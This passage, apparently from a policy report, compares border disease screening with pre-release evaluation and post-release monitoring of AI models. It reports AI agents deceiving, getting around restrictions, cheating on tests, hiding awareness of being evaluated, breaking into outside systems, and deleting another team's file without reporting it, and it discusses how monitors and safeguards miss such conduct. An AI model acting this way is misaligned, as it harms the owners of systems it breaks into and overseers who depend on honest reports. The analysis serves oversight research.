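The 13.7% is an extreme case. Skittrall assumed the change in behaviour and did not measure it. Batteux and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than half of people with symptoms fully isolated anyway, which leaves fewer people who could relax their precautions after a negative result. The reversal in the table could still happen on a smaller scale, and test results alone would not show it.

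A release gate could mislead a developer in the same way. If a company trusted its gate so much that it took less care during training, more of its models would be dangerous when they reached the evaluations. The evaluations would catch more of these models, which would make the gate look more effective, but they would also let more through.

### What a passed evaluation permits

With AI models, some of the relaxation after a pass is deliberate, much as it was in Tübingen's scheme. If a dangerous model wrongly scores below OpenAI's High threshold, for example, it can be released with fewer protections than it needs, even if everyone at the company remains cautious.

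Whether the gate increases harm depends on what the developer would have done without it. If the developer would have released every model without safeguards, the models that the gate misses are no more dangerous than before. But suppose the developer would have put safeguards on every model that prevented a share m of the harm. Then 1 − m of the harm remains without the gate, and 1 − s remains with a gate that removes a share s and no safeguards on the models that pass. The gate therefore increases harm whenever m is larger than s. For example, replacing safeguards that prevent 40% of the harm with a gate that prevents 34% would increase the remaining harm from 60% to 66%.

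Developers have not always become less careful after a model passed an evaluation. OpenAI still restricted and monitored its long-running model after evaluating it, and Anthropic kept its biological safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 despite a fairly reassuring judgement about new weapons.

There are also signs of overconfidence, such as Anthropic's habit of reading only a sample of its test records and METR's trust in OpenAI's internal monitoring. But Anthropic may have read a sample to save time, and METR had some evidence for its view. We can't blame a passed evaluation for either unless we know how careful Anthropic or METR would have been without one.

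Buyers and users could become less careful too. A company might let an AI agent act without approval because the model passed its tests, and an employee might stop checking its work. Many users never read an evaluation, so a general belief that someone tests these models could affect their behaviour more than any single result. As a loose parallel, *COVID-19 vaccination, risk-compensatory behaviours, and contacts in the UK* (Buckell, Jones and colleagues, 2023) found that people's behaviour responded to vaccination across the population but not to their own vaccination.

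Because a regulator has limited staff, it may reasonably spend less time on models that have passed a good test. But if the test missed a problem in one of those models, the regulator is then less likely to find it.

### How developers and officials word results

AI developers and testers often state that a risk remains. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic adds the words "with some uncertainty" to its judgement about new biological weapons. This wording resembles the improved message in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues. It probably helps readers understand that the model has not been proved safe, but they can't tell from it how large the uncertainty is.

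Caveats help only readers who see them. METR warned that none of its time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol was robust, but still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Someone who hears only that conclusion is in the same position as someone told only "your test is negative".

Buyers can misread OpenAI's labels in both directions. They may take High as proof that a model is dangerous, when OpenAI may only have been unable to rule that out. They may also take the finding that GPT-5.6 is not High in self-improvement as a fixed fact about the model, although better elicitation could later show otherwise.

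The federal scheme's term "covered frontier model" could mislead people, much as "immunity test" did. A customer who learned that a model was not a covered frontier model might conclude that the government had found it safe in general, although the classified benchmark measures only hacking ability.

A more careful statement would name the danger, describe how hard the testers tried to find it, and add that a model with the ability could still have passed. The COVID-19 experiment suggests that one short sentence about the remaining risk can greatly improve understanding. But it gives no reason to expect that the sentence alone would make buyers keep their safeguards.

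### How to measure relaxation after a pass

An experiment could separately measure whether buyers misread a pass, how safe it makes them feel, and whether it changes what they do. Researchers would recruit people who set up AI agents at work, give them all the same agent, and randomly assign them to see no evaluation result, a pass, or a pass with a sentence about the remaining risk. A short questionnaire would record what the buyers thought the result meant and how safe they felt. Researchers would use the software's logs to check which permissions the buyers granted and whether they required human approval for risky actions. They would also plant harmless errors in the agent's work and count how many the buyers caught, since people tend to overstate how careful they are.

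Such an experiment would need to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level:

people per group ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of buyers in each group who require human approval. The researchers would need about 385 buyers in each group to detect a fall from 60% to 50%, and about 2,400 in each to detect a fall from 60% to 56%. A smaller experiment might well miss a real effect, and even a small effect is enough to cancel the benefit of a weak gate.

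Too few leading developers exist for an experiment that compares whole companies, but one company could adapt the Indiana trial for its own staff. If the people who monitor a model didn't already know about its clean results, the company could tell some of them immediately and the others four weeks later. It could then plant examples of misbehaviour to see which group was watching more closely. To study regulators, researchers could compare how many questions officials ask about similar models that have and have not passed.

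## Does follow-up after arrival find what the border check missed?

Health officials can test travellers again a few days after the border check, quarantine them, or ask them to report symptoms until the danger has passed. Several governments did this during COVID-19, and their records show how many infections turned up only after the border check.

Whether follow-up can find an infected traveller depends on why the border check missed them. Most infected travellers that fever scanners miss are either still incubating when they land or never develop symptoms.

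| Follow-up | Missed infections it can find | Infections it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test on arrival | People without symptoms who carry enough virus | People infected in the last few days |
| Second test days later | People who were incubating on arrival, and errors of the first test | People who skip it, and its own errors |
| Quarantine with testing | The same, while limiting spread in the meantime | People who catch the virus late in their stay |
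| Monitoring at home | People who fall ill later | People who never have symptoms or don't report them |

Whether a laboratory test finds an infection depends heavily on when it is taken. In *Managing the risk of a COVID-19 outbreak from border arrivals*, Steyn, Plank and colleagues (2021) assume that a PCR test, which looks for the virus's genetic material, finds very few infections in the first three days. They put its peak sensitivity at eight days after infection, when it detects about 80% of infections in people who develop symptoms and about 52% in those who don't.

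A test can also miss someone who is already ill. *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 Infection among Returnees to Japan* reports that Japan tested 566 people returning from Wuhan in early 2020. Of the 63 who had symptoms on the first day, two tested positive immediately. Another two, both with pneumonia, tested positive only on days 3 and 6.

### How many infections only a later test found

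In September and October 2020, 16,361 travellers landing in Toronto volunteered to swab themselves on arrival and again on days 7 and 14 of a compulsory quarantine. Goel, Bulir and colleagues report 248 infections in *COVID-19 international border surveillance at Toronto's Pearson Airport*, 81 of them found by the later tests. All the volunteers had told border officers that they had no symptoms, so a symptom questionnaire would have let all 248 infected travellers through.

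Iceland tested most arrivals once from June 2020, and some of them twice from July. From 19 August it required arrivals either to take two tests with five days of quarantine in between, or to quarantine for 14 days without a test. *Minnisblað sóttvarnalæknis varðandi tillögur að skimunum á landamærum vegna COVID-19* (Guðnason, 2020), a memo by the country's chief epidemiologist, reports 262 infections under the new rules by early November, 59 of them found only by the second test.

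Germany tested passengers on 19 flights from Cape Town to Munich in late 2021, just after the Omicron variant emerged. *SARS-CoV-2 Prevalence on and Incidence after Arrival in Travelers on Direct Flights* also includes a survey of these passengers about later tests.

| Travellers | Found on arrival | Found only later | Share found only later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland, Aug–Nov 2020 | 203 | 59 | 23% |
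| Toronto, Sep–Oct 2020 | 167 | 81 | 33% |
| Iceland, Apr–Jun 2021, with a negative test before travel | 31 | 21 | 40% |
| Munich, Nov–Dec 2021, those who answered the survey | 26 | 21 | 45% |

The Munich figure is the weakest, because only 19% of those tested answered the survey and some may have caught the virus in Germany. In Toronto, 8% to 20% of volunteers dropped out, depending on the stage. When Goel and colleagues assumed that 1% of the dropouts were infected, the total number of infections rose to 292 and the share found only later rose to 43%. On the other hand, 6 of the 14 infections found on day 14 involved very little virus and may have been old.

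The 2021 figures for Iceland come from Guðnason's *Minnisblað sóttvarnalæknis varðandi sóttvarnaaðgerðir á landamærum vegna COVID-19* (2021). These travellers had all tested negative within 72 hours before boarding. That earlier test probably kept many people with detectable infections off the plane, leaving fewer for the arrival test to find. But with only 52 cases, the 95% interval around the 40% runs from about 28% to 54%.

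The first row implies that Iceland's arrival test had a sensitivity of 77% only if the second test found everyone the first had missed. If the second test found 80% of them, the first had missed about 74 people and its sensitivity was about 73% (203 ÷ 277). Infections contracted after landing would push the estimate up.

### Alaska's choice of test or quarantine

Alaska ran a much larger programme. From 6 June to 14 November 2020, 386,435 people flew into the state. Ohlsen, Porter and colleagues report in *Airport Traveler Testing Program for SARS-CoV-2* that 48% brought a negative or pending test result, 29% took a test at the airport and 10% chose 14 days of quarantine without a test. Most of the remaining 13% were exempt, for example because their employer had its own safety plan, but some left the airport before anyone could screen them.

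Alaska's airport tests came back positive 951 times, or once per 406 arrivals, whereas federal symptom screening that year found one case per 85,000 travellers. Low prevalence probably doesn't explain most of that gap, since about one in 590 of the screened travellers whom Shaum and colleagues followed to Colorado turned out to be infected. Alaska budgeted $26 million for June to December, or about $27,000 per infection found, while the federal programme spent more than $6 million per case.

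Alaska's figures don't show how many more cases a second test found. For most of the period, the state asked many travellers to take another test 7 to 14 days after arriving. Airport sites tested 15,112 people besides the new arrivals, mostly for this second test, but reported the positive results from both groups together. The state made the second test optional in mid-October. In October and November, 2.6% of airport tests were positive, up from less than 1% before.

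Fewer than ten travellers a week refused to register or be screened, even though nobody enforced the rules. Alaska did not collect full data on whether people then stayed in quarantine. Visitors from other states who tested positive were often hard to reach. In mid-November Alaska began requiring all arriving travellers to file a plan for where they would isolate if they tested positive.

### Quarantine, and how the virus got out of it

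New Zealand gave travellers less choice. With few exceptions, they had to spend 14 days in a government quarantine hotel and take tests on about days 3 and 12. Steyn and colleagues modelled this policy and some weaker ones. The figures below assume that each infected person in the hotel infects 0.1 others on average.

| Policy | Infected arrivals that lead to the release of someone still infectious |
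|---|---|
| Tests at departure and arrival, no quarantine | About 50% |
| 5 days of quarantine, test on day 3 | About 25% |
| 14 days of quarantine, no routine tests | 4% |
| 14 days of quarantine, tests on days 3 and 12 | About 2% |

Most of the protection comes from the length of the stay, because nearly all infections have run their course by the end. Even if every test misses an infected traveller, the stay keeps them away from the public while they are infectious. Routine tests matter more when the virus spreads inside the hotel. If each case infects 0.5 others on average, a 14-day stay without routine tests would release someone infectious for 28% of infected arrivals.

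Plank, Lustig and colleagues (2022) report in *New Zealand's border quarantine has intercepted thousands of COVID cases* that the system had intercepted more than 2,000 cases by February 2022. They argue that without it the country would almost certainly have had a large Omicron wave in December and January, as many Australian states did. New Zealand used the delay to give booster doses and begin vaccinating young children. The delay was far more useful than the few days that symptom screening was estimated to gain in 2009. However, Plank and colleagues had helped to model the policy, so they were not disinterested.

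Four notable outbreaks probably began in the quarantine facilities. Routine testing of border workers stopped several other leaks from spreading. One traveller fell ill in the community after completing 14 days of quarantine and testing negative twice. *Transmission of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome Coronavirus 2 during Border Quarantine* linked the case to a chain of infections that had spread on flights and, probably, through the air between people who never met.

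Some infections found by a late test are therefore ones that people caught in quarantine. Steyn and colleagues suggest detecting this by looking at the share of detected cases that turn up in the second week. If nobody catches the virus in the hotel, that share should be about 17%, made up of cases the earlier checks missed. A share of 20% or more suggests that guests are infecting one another.

Iceland had more trouble keeping people apart. In the summer of 2020 it asked some travellers to follow a mild form of quarantine between their two tests. Many found the rules confusing, some broke them, and officials struggled to check compliance, according to Guðnason's *Minnisblað sóttvarnalæknis varðandi aðgerðir á landamærum eftir 15. september 2020* (2020). Full quarantine was easier to supervise, but it didn't prevent all transmission either. Between April and late June 2021 the country recorded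 346 domestic infections, and sequencing traced most of them to a few travellers. The border tests had detected all of these travellers, some at the first test and some at the second, but they had passed the virus on during quarantine or isolation.

Travellers also had a financial reason to choose the weaker option, because Iceland charged for the tests but not for 14 days of quarantine without them. Only 2.6% of arrivals took the free option in October 2020, but Guðnason thought this was because border officers worked hard to talk people out of it. He doubted that visitors staying a few days would keep to quarantine. Iceland removed the option in January 2021, as the Icelandic Tourist Board announced in *Covid-19 screening mandatory for arriving passengers until spring*.

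Quarantine is hard on the people in it. The Toronto volunteers' average well-being score fell from 19.8 out of 25 on arrival to 15.5 a week later.

### Monitoring travellers at home

Monitoring at home restricts travellers much less. It suits Ebola because infected people generally don't spread the virus before they have symptoms, which nearly always appear within 21 days of exposure. During the West African epidemic, American health departments asked travellers from the affected countries to take their temperature twice a day for 21 days and report any fever or other symptom. Anyone who fell ill could go straight into isolation for a test.

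Follow-up after arrival can find people whom no airport scanner could detect, such as the two health workers who left Freetown before they had a fever. But it takes a lot of work for each case. Checking the 1,993 people screened at American airports in October and November 2014 once a day for 21 days would take about 42,000 checks.

COVID-19 suited the method less well, because people could spread it before or without feeling ill. *Detection of imported COVID-19 cases worldwide* looked at 271 imported cases from early 2020 in countries that screened at airports. Screening found 14 of them (5.2%), and health observation after arrival found another 11, which raised the share to 9.2%. Follow-up nearly doubled the number caught, but other routes, including quarantine, contact tracing and ordinary medical care, found more than nine in ten cases.

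Taiwan's figures are more balanced. In the study that Kakulu and colleagues cite, 27.7% of imported cases were found in quarantine, 23.4% at health facilities and 16.2% through contact tracing, so about two-thirds were found after the border check.

### Looking for the virus without finding every case

Some surveillance doesn't try to find each infected traveller. Its purpose is to learn which variants are arriving, and for that a sample is enough. Suppose 3,000 people land in a week and 30 of them carry a new variant. If one in ten travellers volunteers a swab and the test detects 80% of infections:

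chance of finding the variant = 1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.8)³⁰ ≈ 92%

On average the programme would find two or three of the 30 carriers, and the rest would go home undetected. It would find fewer if people who felt ill avoided volunteering.

Laboratories can test sewage from aircraft or terminals for genetic traces of the virus without asking passengers to volunteer. *Genomic surveillance of Canadian airport wastewater samples allows early detection* found that samples from the terminals at Toronto's main airport gave an average of four weeks' warning of new variants, though one week was more common. Sewage from aircraft gave no advance warning on average. Nearly 50,000 people work at the airport, so a variant in the terminal's wastewater may already be spreading locally. Wastewater testing also can't identify which passenger was infected, so officials don't know whom to isolate.

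Sequencing, which reads the virus's genetic code, helps show where an outbreak came from. *Covid-19 in Iceland* (Stefansson, 2020) describes how the company deCODE Genetics sent results to Iceland's contact tracers within 48 hours. In the summer of 2020, sequencing showed that groups of patients with no known connection shared one strain, but nobody discovered who had brought it into the country. While an epidemic was growing, the virus gained only about one mutation every two weeks, so several people in a chain of infection could carry identical copies, and sequencing could not show who had infected whom.

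### What successful follow-up had in common

The programmes that found the most missed infections repeated the check, continued for long enough and could isolate the people they found. The time needed depends on the disease. Bays, Bennett and Finnie (2022), in *What effect might border screening have on preventing importation of COVID-19*, added two days of isolation before the test to their earlier model. The modelled share of infected travellers detected rose from 35% to 97% for influenza, which takes about two days to incubate, but only from 9% to 41% for COVID-19 and from 3% to 15% for Ebola. In another model, included in the review by Kakulu and colleagues, seven days of quarantine without tests cut the risk of importing COVID-19 by 55%, and 14 days cut it by 91%.

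Officials who know how long the risk lasts can also stop follow-up once the risk has passed. They no longer need to phone a traveller who is well 21 days after leaving an Ebola outbreak.

Isolation requires legal power and a way to reach people. The National Academies' *Disease Control and Response Efforts* explains that the US government can order quarantine for certain diseases and punish people who break it, but rarely does so and leaves most of the work to state and local authorities. Many contact details from the federal COVID-19 programme went unused, partly because some states declined them and others had no time to call people. Tracing a sick passenger's contacts usually began only after a diagnosis, which could come weeks after the flight.

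## How well can AI models be watched after release?

Health departments often could not reach the travellers they wanted to follow. The developer of a closed model rarely has that problem, because the model runs on the developer's own servers. The developer can record what people ask of the model, look for signs of problems and switch it off.

Post-release surveillance has six parts. The developer monitors how people use the model, and reviewers examine flagged cases. Users, customers and victims report incidents. The developer periodically re-evaluates the released system, and outsiders test it too. Finally, someone needs the power to restrict or withdraw the model if any of this reveals a danger.

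*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) gives three aims for monitoring: to check that a system behaves as expected in real use, to track unforeseen outputs, and to find unexpected consequences when people use it in new settings. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. It covers everything from whether the service stays online to whether it harms society. Among the many gaps it lists are that there are no agreed standards for monitoring, companies have few ways to share what they learn, and practitioners disagree about who should monitor and how often.

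The list comes from three workshops in spring 2025 and 87 papers. It is a good guide to what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't measure how often monitoring fails. For that, we have to look at the few figures developers and outside testers have published.

### Monitoring use and reviewing the flags

Some of the most detailed figures come from OpenAI's monitoring of coding agents that its own staff use. A developer could watch customers' agents in much the same way. AINews reports that a monitor built on GPT-5.4 reviewed tens of millions of agent runs. The most common problems were getting around restrictions, deception and concealing uncertainty, each in less than 1% of traffic. According to Blockchain News, the monitor covered more than 99.9% of traffic and reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of it ending.

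Even 0.1% of ten million runs is 10,000 runs. The runs that escaped the monitor came from unusual or local setups, so they were not a random sample. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in evaluations that OpenAI did not monitor in this way. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later estimate that its newer monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI already knew what had happened when it made the estimate, so the estimate may be optimistic. But it suggests that the missing coverage mattered more than any weakness in the monitor.

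Estimating a monitor's sensitivity requires a second source of cases, like the one Hale and colleagues had in Auckland. OpenAI used staff reports, and according to Blockchain News, the monitor had caught every interaction that employees independently reported. This is more reassuring if there were many reports. By the same rule of thumb as for clean test runs, a monitor that missed none of 30 reported cases could still be missing about 10% of such cases, and one that missed none of 300 could be missing about 1%. Staff also tend to report what they can easily notice, so the monitor could do worse on subtler misbehaviour.

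False alarms are a problem here for the same reason as at airports. Suppose an agent does something seriously harmful in one of every 100,000 runs, and a monitor with 90% sensitivity and 99.9% specificity checks ten million runs. The monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful runs and flags about 10,000 harmless ones. Reviewing every flag for five minutes would take about 840 hours.

Developers therefore add stages, much as airports add secondary screening. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines four automated layers before the human responders: probes that read the model's internal activity, a second model that reviews what the first did, an agent that investigates, and a further automated investigation. Extra layers can discard real cases along with false alarms. If each of four layers forwarded 95% of the harmful runs it received, only about 81% (0.95⁴) would reach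 a person.

### Monitors that read a model's internal activity

Many monitors depend heavily on a model's written reasoning, which may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

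Asking a model afterwards what it did cannot replace monitoring it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that models questioned about their attempts to cheat did not always admit to them, and said the behaviour was wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but a monitor that relied on their answers would still miss some of the cheating.

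Researchers are therefore trying to read the activity inside the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one method. A model's internal state at any point is a long list of numbers. The researchers train one copy of the model to describe those numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain.

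Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method uncovered cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write that down. A monitor of its written reasoning would have missed these cases. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand, so a fluent description could still be wrong.

Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey wrote that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. They may still be useful as a second check, because they can catch things that never appear in the text a model writes.

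### Incident reports

Monitoring covers what happens on the developer's servers, but much of the harm happens elsewhere. A fraud victim may never have used the model that wrote the message that deceived them. Such harm comes to light only if someone reports it and someone else connects it to the model.

Rao and colleagues found several reasons why monitoring AI models after release often fails. People disagree about what counts as an AI incident, existing databases use different criteria, and it is unclear which incidents to report where. Companies have little incentive to publish bad news about their own products. Workshop participants added that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and that users either ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Some harms, such as slightly worse advice to thousands of people, are also spread too thinly for any one person to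 notice.

Outside testers can report incidents too. On 4 August 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during its hacking tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its cyber safeguards. The report is useful evidence about the model, but it gives little indication of how often ordinary customers would see such behaviour.

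### What the law requires after release

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a framework for managing serious risks, including those from internal use. A developer that breaks its framework faces fines of up to $1 million per violation, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

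The act also requires incident reports. As passed in 2025, it gives developers 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident", and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Four kinds of event qualify:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
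- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The first three apply only after harm has occurred, so a near miss has to fit the fourth, which is narrow. Because the Hugging Face breach injured nobody, it would probably count only under the fourth, if at all.

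In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which sets deadlines for the first report:

| Serious incident | Deadline under the EU code |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
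| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Under both the Californian act and the EU code, the reporting deadline is counted from when the developer learns of the incident, so it doesn't make developers look for incidents. Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August, and a 15-day limit would not have sped up that discovery.

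The public can't yet judge how well either system works. SB 53 calls for annual summaries of incident reports from January 2027, with the details anonymised and combined. Outsiders know about the incidents of 2026 mostly from the companies' own posts, Hugging Face and testers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy. It recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

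### Testing again, and from outside

A released model needs new tests when people find better ways to use or attack it. Anthropic, for example, paid outsiders to look for ways past its biological-weapons filters between April and September 2026. It also built an automated attacker and aimed to make it at least as good as all those participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal in October, though that is Anthropic's own judgement. An advantage of an automated attacker is that the company can run it again whenever the filters change.

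Most public safety data comes from developers, as InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) points out. On 1 December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which offers an outside comparison. Gray Swan runs its own tests on each new release and publishes every result. It keeps the test questions private so that they don't end up in training data. The tracker has reports on 78 models and uses 17 benchmarks.

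| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated | Attacks that broke chemical safeguards | Attacks that broke biological safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 5.7% | 6.2% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 environments. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file another team was using and finished without reporting it. The worst two models cheated far more often than those in the table, Grok 4.7 in 50.9% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

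Differences this large help customers choose a model, but they don't show how often a model will cheat in a particular workplace, because Gray Swan chose the scenarios. Since models are mainly tested when they are released, the tracker is better at comparing models than at showing how one model's risk changes as people give it new tools.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions to find new attacks. In one held from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker facing the 0.3% rate would have an even chance of succeeding within about 230 attempts. But only about a quarter of the participants broke any model, so the average rate is too low for skilled attackers and too high for everyone else.

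Some outsiders have begun to examine developers' monitoring from the inside. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks in March trying to get past part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. This is good evidence that the monitoring had gaps, but it doesn't show how much misbehaviour went undetected. METR and Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach, but could not query the main model involved.

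Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that these evaluators will also report incidents and track how well the company oversees its AI agents.

Without that access, outside review can be limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's August report for METR, using only the report itself. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. Even so, reviewers who rely only on a company's account can't discover what the company failed to notice.

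### Does the case for continuous surveillance hold?

The argument for continuous surveillance is based on the claim that some dangers appear only in use. For it to work, whoever is watching must be able to see that use, recognise harm, and act early enough to prevent most of it.

OpenAI's long-running model passed its evaluations and then misbehaved when staff used it, which is strong evidence that some dangers appear only in use. But this doesn't show that monitoring must continue at full strength for as long as anyone uses a model. Health officials could stop following a traveller who was still healthy 21 days after a possible exposure to Ebola. There is no equivalent date for a model, and Rao and colleagues list when to stop re-evaluating one as an open question. A sensible developer might monitor a model most closely just after release and again whenever it gains tools, abilities or new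 kinds of user.

Seeing how people use a model is harder. Activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and promises to business customers may prevent it from sharing more. A business that builds an app on a model may know its own users but not how the model works, while the model's developer doesn't know what the app does with the answers. Employees also use AI through personal accounts, which their employers can't see.

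Developers can reduce the conflict between monitoring and privacy by analysing conversations in bulk. Anthropic's Clio tool does this by summarising patterns across many users. It loses detail and can't establish what a user intended, so it is better at spotting common problems than at finding one dangerous person.

The developer of an open-weight model sees almost nothing of how it is used, because people can run it on their own machines and remove its safeguards without telling anyone. Gray Swan can still test such models, and police or security firms may find traces of misuse. Buyers can use this evidence to avoid a weak model, and its developer can be more careful with the next one. But workshop participants described open-weight models as "impossible to retract", and a warning doesn't remove copies attackers already have.

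Even with full access, watchers may disagree about whether they have found harm. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a tool used in American courts to predict who will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high-risk more often than others. The developer replied that a given score meant the same thing for every group. The two sides defined fairness differently, so more monitoring could not have settled the dispute. Developers of general-purpose models need to agree in advance on what would count as a violation, at least for the dangers they can name.

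AI companies do even worse on previously unknown risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, most of the 12 companies scored near zero on commitments to look for them.

The speed of the response varies enormously:

| Event | First sign | Recognition | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitored OpenAI coding agent misbehaves | During the run | Automated review after the run | Up to 30 minutes after the run ends |
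| OpenAI's agents leave each other messages, then break into Hugging Face | 12 May 2026 | OpenAI connects the breach to its models on 20 July | 69 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | Anthropic finds the incident in August | About seven months |

In the two cases with long delays, OpenAI and Anthropic were not using the kind of monitoring that could have caught the problem sooner. All three cases also come from inside the companies, where developers can see more than they can at a customer's office, so harm among customers could take longer to recognise.

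Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers have to correct a live model quickly once they find a problem, which rules out retraining it from scratch. They can instead add a filter, withdraw a feature or turn the model off. Anthropic showed in June that a model can be turned off, when it disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users after the government's restrictions. But the more customers depend on a model, the more damage a false alarm does, so a developer may hesitate when it needs to act quickly.

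### A slow, reversible harm

Suppose a closed model handles 200,000 refund requests a day for online shops and wrongly refuses one in 2,000, a fault the developer's tests missed. The model makes 100 mistakes a day, and the fault would last a year if nobody noticed it.

The developer samples 1% of the conversations for review, and reviewers notice half the mistakes in the sample. They find one mistake every two days on average (100 mistakes a day × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.5 a day). If they need ten examples to recognise a pattern, collecting them takes about 20 days, and a repair takes another ten days.

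share of harm prevented = 1 − (days until the repair ÷ days the fault would otherwise last) = 1 − 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 92%

About 3,000 customers have lost money by then, but the shops can find them in the logs and pay them back.

Surveillance can make up for a weak gate here. If the gate catches half of such faults before release and surveillance prevents 92% of the harm from the rest, about 4% of the harm remains (0.5 × 0.08). Without surveillance, a gate that caught 90% of the faults would leave 10% of the harm. The developer would do better to spend its next dollar on reviewers than on more tests, as long as it can still see the conversations. If the shops' contracts kept those conversations private, the reviewers would find nothing and the developer would have to wait for complaints.

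### A fast, irreversible harm

Suppose a model can break into a hospital's network and disable it in 20 minutes, killing patients. A monitor that reviews each run within half an hour after it ends may be too late for the first attack. The developer of a closed model can still prevent a second attack by shutting down the attacker's account, but the developer of an open-weight model would not see the first attack and could not prevent the second.

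*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives a more general reason why irreversible harms are different. Aviation and other dangerous industries became safer partly by learning from accidents, but that approach fails if the first accident is catastrophic.

For the open-weight model, safety depends almost entirely on the gate. If there is a 10% chance that the model has this ability, a gate with 50% sensitivity leaves a 5% chance that the developer releases a model with it. A gate with 99% sensitivity would cut that to 0.1%. But to show that a gate is that sensitive, testers would need to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and miss none, and nobody has that many. A developer that can't rule out the ability by other means, such as a wide safety margin, should therefore not publish the parameters.

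The developer of a closed model can also block harmful requests before the model acts on them. This filter is another gate, which checks every request instead of every model. In Gray Swan's November competition, 0.3% of attempts broke even the most resistant model, so an attacker with unlimited tries would probably succeed.

Surveillance can limit the number of tries. If the developer noticed the failed attempts and closed the account after ten, the attacker's chance of success would be about 3% (1 − 0.997¹⁰), compared with 50% after 230 attempts. But the attacker can open another account, and if a hundred attackers had one account each, the chance that at least one of them succeeded would still be about 95%. The developer could offer the model only to users whose identities it has checked, which makes new accounts harder to get. If the remaining chance of deaths is too high, the developer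 should not release the model.
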